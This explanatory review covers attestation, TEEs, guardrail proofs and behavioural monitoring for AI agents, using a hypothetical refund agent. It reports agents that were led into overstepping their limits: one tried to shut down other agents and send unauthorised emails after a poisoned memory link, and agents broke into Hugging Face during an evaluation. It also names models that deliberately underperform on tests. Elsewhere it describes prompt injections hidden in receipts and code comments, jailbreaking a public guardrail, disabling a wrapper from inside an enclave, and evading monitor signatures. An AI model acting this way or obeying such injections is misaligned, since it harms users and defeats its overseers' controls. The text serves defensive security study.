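*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), a paper on services that forward requests to language models, states that attestation proves the identity of code, "not benignity". Otsuka and colleagues write that a TEE runs any code it receives, and that neither attestation nor an audit log can verify that an agent's intent was legitimate.

Many developers will not publish their agent's code, so outsiders have nothing to audit. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a possible solution in which a language model inside a TEE checks the private code for known vulnerabilities, unsafe dependencies and backdoors. The TEE signs the model's assessment together with the code's hash. Anyone who later sees that hash in an agent's evidence can look up the assessment without seeing the code.

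*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) presents an auditor of this kind, which uses tools to search private files and answer questions about them. It can run a small model entirely inside the TEE or send its questions to a larger commercial model. The larger model handles more complex reasoning, but its provider sees some of the private material.

With either model, the signature shows only that the auditor produced a certain verdict, which may be wrong. A dishonest developer could also hide instructions to the auditor in the comments of the audited code.

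### Proof-of-Guardrail

A developer can instead keep the agent private and prove only that a public guardrail checked it. Jin and colleagues built a system for this called Proof-of-Guardrail, whose speed and cost came up earlier. It is meant for people who use an agent that someone else runs and who have only the developer's word that it has a guardrail. The system works like this:

1. The developer puts the guardrail and a wrapper program into one public software image. The wrapper passes the agent's inputs, answers and tool calls through the guardrail.
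2. The enclave starts, and the hardware measures the image.
3. The developer loads the private agent. The measurement doesn't cover the agent, so it reveals nothing about the agent's prompt.
4. A user sends a question x, and the guarded agent produces a response r. The wrapper calculates the hash d = H(x, r), and the hardware signs d together with the measurement.
5. The user checks the signature, compares the measurement with that of the public image, and recalculates d from the question and the response.

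If every comparison succeeds, the public wrapper handled this question and this response. The user still knows nothing about the agent behind the wrapper, which the developer could replace every day without changing the measurement.

The researchers tried the system on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, with GPT-5.1 as its language model. They changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the evidence in 100 and the response in another 100. Verification correctly failed every time. These trials show that the comparisons work, but they did not include a developer who leaves the guardrail intact and tries to fool it.

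Jin and colleagues consider the added delay of 25 to 38% acceptable for a chatbot. They suggest that developers in a market with little trust might find it worthwhile to pay 18.5 times as much per hour for servers.

The guardrails made many mistakes. Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, missed 46% of unsafe examples (recall 0.54), and 41% of the examples it flagged were safe (precision 0.59). The other guardrail, a fact-checking program called Loki, caught 81% of false answers but also rejected 39% of true ones. The evidence would be equally valid whether the response that passed the guardrail was safe or unsafe.

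A dishonest developer can cause errors deliberately rather than wait for them to happen by chance. Because the guardrail has to be public, the developer can try different wordings on it in private until one gets past, which is known as jailbreaking. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that presents a valid proof along with false advice. They therefore warn against interpreting or advertising proof-of-guardrail as proof of safety.

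The private agent might also attack the wrapper from inside. If it can run commands in the enclave, it may be able to switch off the guardrail after the hardware has measured it. The researchers suggest letting the developer load only prompts, which cannot execute by themselves. They also want users to insist on guardrails that the research community has tested, although they admit that most users will have to trust the community's judgement.

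Two details of the experiment weaken the proof further. An outside company ran Llama Guard, so the measured code shows what the code sent to that company to be checked, but not which model answered. And in the demonstration on Telegram, a messaging service, the signed hash covered the response but not the question. A dishonest shop could obtain a signed "Yes, you can still return it" for a coat bought last week, then show the same reply to someone who asked about a coat bought last year. The refund company should require a signed hash that covers both the question and the response.

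### Why prompt injection leaves the measurements unchanged

A prompt injection can turn the refund agent against the company without altering any measured software. Suppose a customer attaches a receipt containing an instruction, in white text on a white background, to email the last hundred orders to an outside address. The agent's program reads the receipt, as it should, and passes the text to the model. The model produces a request to send the email, and the program forwards it to the email tool. The program, weights, system prompt and tool definitions are all still as the company approved them. If the verifier requests new evidence a second later, it will receive the correct measurements with a new nonce.

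*Caging the Agents* (2026), a paper on agents in healthcare, attributes prompt injection to the way language models process input. Instructions and data reach the model as one sequence of tokens (short pieces of text), and nothing in that sequence reliably separates them. The paper concludes that prompt injection is a structural feature rather than a fixable bug.

It also recounts a case documented by Shapira and colleagues. An outsider persuaded an agent to help write a "constitution" and to keep a link to it in its memory file. The document was on a public website where the outsider could edit it, and the outsider later added "holidays" that prescribed certain behaviour. The agent then tried to shut down other agents, remove people from a chat server and send unauthorised emails. Even a hash of the memory file would not have detected this edit, because it changed only the linked document.

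Even defining what the agent should have done is hard. The classical definition of integrity in computer security requires that untrusted inputs do not influence trusted outputs. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) points out that a useful agent breaks this rule by design. For example, a customer's complaint is an untrusted input, but it has to influence whether the refund agent pays.

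The paper proposes comparing the agent with an imaginary reference agent, which follows the same plan but has a model that never obeys instructions in untrusted content. The customer's text may influence the real agent only in ways that it could also influence the reference agent. So a receipt may change the size of a refund, but it may not cause the agent to email a stranger. The paper applies the same idea to a program split between a TEE and an ordinary host, because the host can return false values to the protected code, much as untrusted text can mislead a model.

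This is a standard for analysing a design. The company cannot use it to test each message, since no model is known to ignore every injected instruction.

### Comparing the agent's actions with its task

An agent's actions might reveal a hijacking that the measurements cannot. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) proposes "behavioural attestation", which compares what an agent does with limits derived from its task. The proposed system, AEGIS, is for supercomputers, where many users share storage and machines. It is meant to detect a "hijacked authorised agent", which has a real user's credentials and so passes every check on identity and permissions.

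AEGIS has four parts:

1. The constraint manager turns the task into a profile of limits. These cover the files the agent may open, the servers it may contact, the tools it may run, how much data it may send, and whether it may share data with other agents. A person can write the profile, start from a template, or have a language model derive it from a description of the task.
2. A monitoring program on each machine records when the agent opens files, connects to servers or starts programs. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature for running small programs inside the operating system's kernel. Once a second, by default, it signs a report and sends it off.
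3. A central verifier compares each report with the profile. It also looks for patterns across agents, such as one agent writing a file that another reads soon afterwards.
4. An enforcement program slows the agent down, cuts off its access to shared files, suspends it, or stops it and revokes its credentials, depending on how serious the violation is.

The researchers staged four classes of attack on a real server, three times each.

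| Attack | What revealed it | Median data sent before detection |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in a file on shared storage | A forbidden file and an unapproved server | 68 bytes |
| Instructions left in a temporary folder by another user's job on the same machine | An unapproved server | 50 bytes |
| Instructions returned by a compromised tool | A sensitive file and a breach of the rules on sending data | 519 bytes |
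| Two agents that cooperate, one collecting data and the other sending it out | A forbidden file and the pattern of one agent writing and the other reading | 503 bytes |

AEGIS detected all twelve attempts, with a median delay of about half a second because each attack began midway through a one-second reporting interval. With reports every ten seconds, the delay rose to five seconds. The verifier used less than 0.055% of the processor's time in these runs. The monitoring itself added more overhead, at least in a stress test that only opened or read files, where those operations took 24 to 28% longer.

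In a separate simulation, the constraints and the comparison between agents detected three of four attacks. Adding signatures, which are patterns typical of known injections, made it possible to detect the fourth, an attack by a compromised tool. On the real server, an attack of the same class broke the rules on files and data, so detection without signatures seems to depend on how the attacker builds the attack. The signatures are off by default, and an attacker can often avoid known patterns by rewording the instruction.

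Li and colleagues also tested four simpler defences on the same attack traces. A filter on outgoing data, an audit of file access and a strict sandbox each detected two of the four attacks. Software that checked each agent separately for unusual behaviour detected none.

AEGIS raised no false alarms in six ordinary workflows with 42 actions. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. Even if the 42 actions were a random selection of normal work, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 7% (at 95% confidence). Li and colleagues note that the result does not rule out false alarms.

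AEGIS responds to a violation only after it has happened. The attacks in the tests were small, so they stole only a few hundred bytes. At 100 megabytes a second, an agent could send 50 megabytes in half a second, and stopping it takes further time. For the refund company, even one email containing customer records may be unacceptable, so its action gate has to block that email before it is sent.

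The reports also depend on software that an administrator can change. Li and colleagues assume that attackers have no administrator rights and that the kernel, the monitoring program and the job scheduler are sound. No TEE signs the reports, so a dishonest cloud operator could alter the monitoring program and have it sign reports of perfect behaviour. The refund company could put the monitoring program in its confidential virtual machine and measure it, as long as the agent had no administrator rights there. Li and colleagues did not test this design.

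In April 2026, *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* listed the lack of hardware-backed evidence about agents' actions as an open gap. It calls for a trusted execution environment (TEE) to show that someone with authority approved each action. According to the survey, this is likely to be a significant engineering challenge because models need a lot of memory, stream their output and can respond differently to the same input.

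### Harm inside the limits

A profile for the refund agent might allow it to access only the order database, the payment service and its language model provider. AEGIS would then detect an injected instruction that made the agent open the payroll file, but not one that made it refund 500 dollars instead of 50, because the agent would contact the same payment service in the same way. AEGIS might also miss an agent that hides customer records in its requests to the language model, if the extra data stayed within the budget.

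*Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) describes a related problem, in which steps that are each authorised add up to an outcome that nobody approved. The refund agent is allowed to look up a customer's address, but after ten thousand such lookups it holds the company's entire customer list. A limit on lookups would help, but somebody has to foresee the combination to set the limit.

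*The Same Zero* (2026) gives a reason to ask how a defence achieved its test results. Two defences can both let no attacks through in a test and still offer different guarantees. One might keep the payment credential away from the agent, while the other uses a model to recognise suspicious messages. The first will also stop the agent from paying by itself in response to a message nobody has seen before, which the second may fail to recognise. But even the first kind of defence lets through what the paper calls "semantic dangers inside the allowed space", such as a permitted refund to someone who doesn't deserve one.

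### Evidence about test results

Some researchers try to certify a model's performance as well as its identity. Developers already publish model cards, short documents that describe a model's training, accuracy and limitations, but readers have to trust what the developer writes. *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen et al., 2024) uses TEEs to make such claims verifiable, an approach known as property attestation.

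To certify accuracy, an enclave loads the model and a test set, runs the test and signs

H(model), H(test set), accuracy.

The developer then cannot invent a score, run the test on a better model or quietly drop the hard questions. Other enclaves certify how a developer trained a model, which groups of people the training data includes, or which model and input produced a given answer. The verifier keeps a list of the claims each enclave's code may make, so the enclave that measures accuracy cannot sign a statement about training data.

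Fairness shows how far this can go. One measure that Laminator can certify is

| P(refusal for group A) − P(refusal for group B) |,

where P stands for the share of people refused. If a model refuses refunds to 12% of one group and 9% of another, the enclave can sign a difference of 3 percentage points. Someone else has to decide whether 3 points is acceptable and whether this is the right measure of fairness. The test set needs a judgement too, and Duddu and colleagues leave it to outside certifiers, who would vouch that the data is suitable.

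Laminator's experiments ran small models with at most 15 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) in SGX. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to language models with up to 8 billion parameters on Intel TDX and an NVIDIA H100.

Large training sets do not fit in protected memory, so the operator could alter a record on the disk after the enclave has hashed it. Training software also reads the records in random order, which would change an ordinary running hash. The researchers therefore hash each record d together with its position i when the software reads it, and multiply the results:

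dataset hash = h(d₁, 1) × h(d₂, 2) × … × h(dₙ, n), modulo a large prime number.

Multiplication gives the same product in any order, so the random reading order does not affect the result. If the operator swaps two records, their positions no longer match and the product changes.

With this method, adapting a trained model to new data took at most about 2% longer than the same work on TDX without the extra measurements. A standard multiple-choice test took 1 to 13% longer. A single answer from Llama 3.1 8B took 43.3 seconds, compared with 14.5 without the measurements. Most of the added time went to hashing the model's weights. Over a session of 50 questions, the system hashed the weights only once, and the extra time fell to about 13%. Chantasantitam and colleagues checked the protocol with Tamarin, assuming that the hardware is sound and nobody attacks it physically.

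*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) links a test result to each later reply. An auditor and a regulator first agree on the test. The developer and the auditor then load the encrypted model and the encrypted test into an enclave, so that neither sees the other's secrets. The enclave publishes a signed result in a public log. When a user later sends a question, another enclave checks that it has the model recorded in the log, and returns the answer with signed evidence linking the model, question, answer and test result.

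The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B on Nitro Enclaves, without a GPU, using 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on a comparable server without one and $0.12 on an ordinary GPU. Schnabl and colleagues put the overhead at 21.7 times the cost of a GPU, but that figure matches the server without the enclave, and by their own prices the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. They expect the overhead to fall to perhaps five times with a confidential GPU.

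The design lets a developer test a compressed model in the enclave and offer the full model to the public, with evidence that the compressed model was made from the full one. The full model itself is not tested in the enclave. The compressed model answered 51.4% of multiple-choice questions correctly, while the full model answered 58.9% correctly on the GPU under slightly different settings.

### What a past test shows about a new message

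A certified score describes past answers to a particular set of questions. In the test for toxic language, the compressed model gave toxic answers to about 12 of 500 prompts (2.4%). If those prompts were a random sample of what users write, the true rate would probably lie between 1.4% and 4.2%. Even if none of the answers had been toxic, the true rate could still have been about 0.6%.

This calculation fails when the new messages differ from the old ones. The refund company's customers may write in other languages, attach photographs or complain about products released after the test was written. Attackers are a worse problem because they search for messages that make the model fail. A model that fails on one message in a million can score very well on the test, but an attacker who finds that message can send it a thousand times. Laminator can certify accuracy on inputs that an enclave has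 deliberately distorted, but only for that kind of distortion.

The test may also have covered only the model, not the refund agent's system prompt, tools and memory, which all affect what the agent does. The company can test the whole agent in an enclave with simulated customers, but it needs a new test whenever it changes the prompt, tools or memory.

A genuine score can also mean little if the training data included the test questions, because the model may have remembered the answers. Hashes of the training and test data would not reveal this, because they do not show whether one dataset contains part of the other. Keeping the test secret, as Schnabl and colleagues do, protects against this better. They also mention models that deliberately perform worse in tests than they could. Evidence that the same weights are in use does not show that the model still behaves as it did in the test.

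A certified test is still useful for comparing products and catching developers who lie about their scores. The refund company might refuse any model without a certified test and also keep the action gate.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that OPAQUE, the company that developed TRACE, cites the incident as a reason to adopt signed evidence. OPAQUE argues that written policies and sandbox settings do not prove which controls stayed in force or what a system did. The argument is correct, but OPAQUE has a commercial interest in making it because it sells confidential computing.

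If the organisers had set up attestation beforehand, investigators could have confirmed which model and sandbox settings each machine loaded, and whether anyone had replaced the policy file. A signed log, written by measured software that the agents could not alter, could also have shown which tools the agents called and in what order.

Attestation could not have shown whether the approved sandbox settings left a way out, because a flawed configuration also has a valid hash. It could not have shown why the agents attacked another company, or whether the organisers should have run the evaluation in that form. It would not have protected Hugging Face either, because an intruder who exploits a flaw can get in without presenting evidence. A gate on all outgoing traffic might have blocked the attack if its rules were strict enough, and attestation could then have shown that the gate was running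 with those rules.
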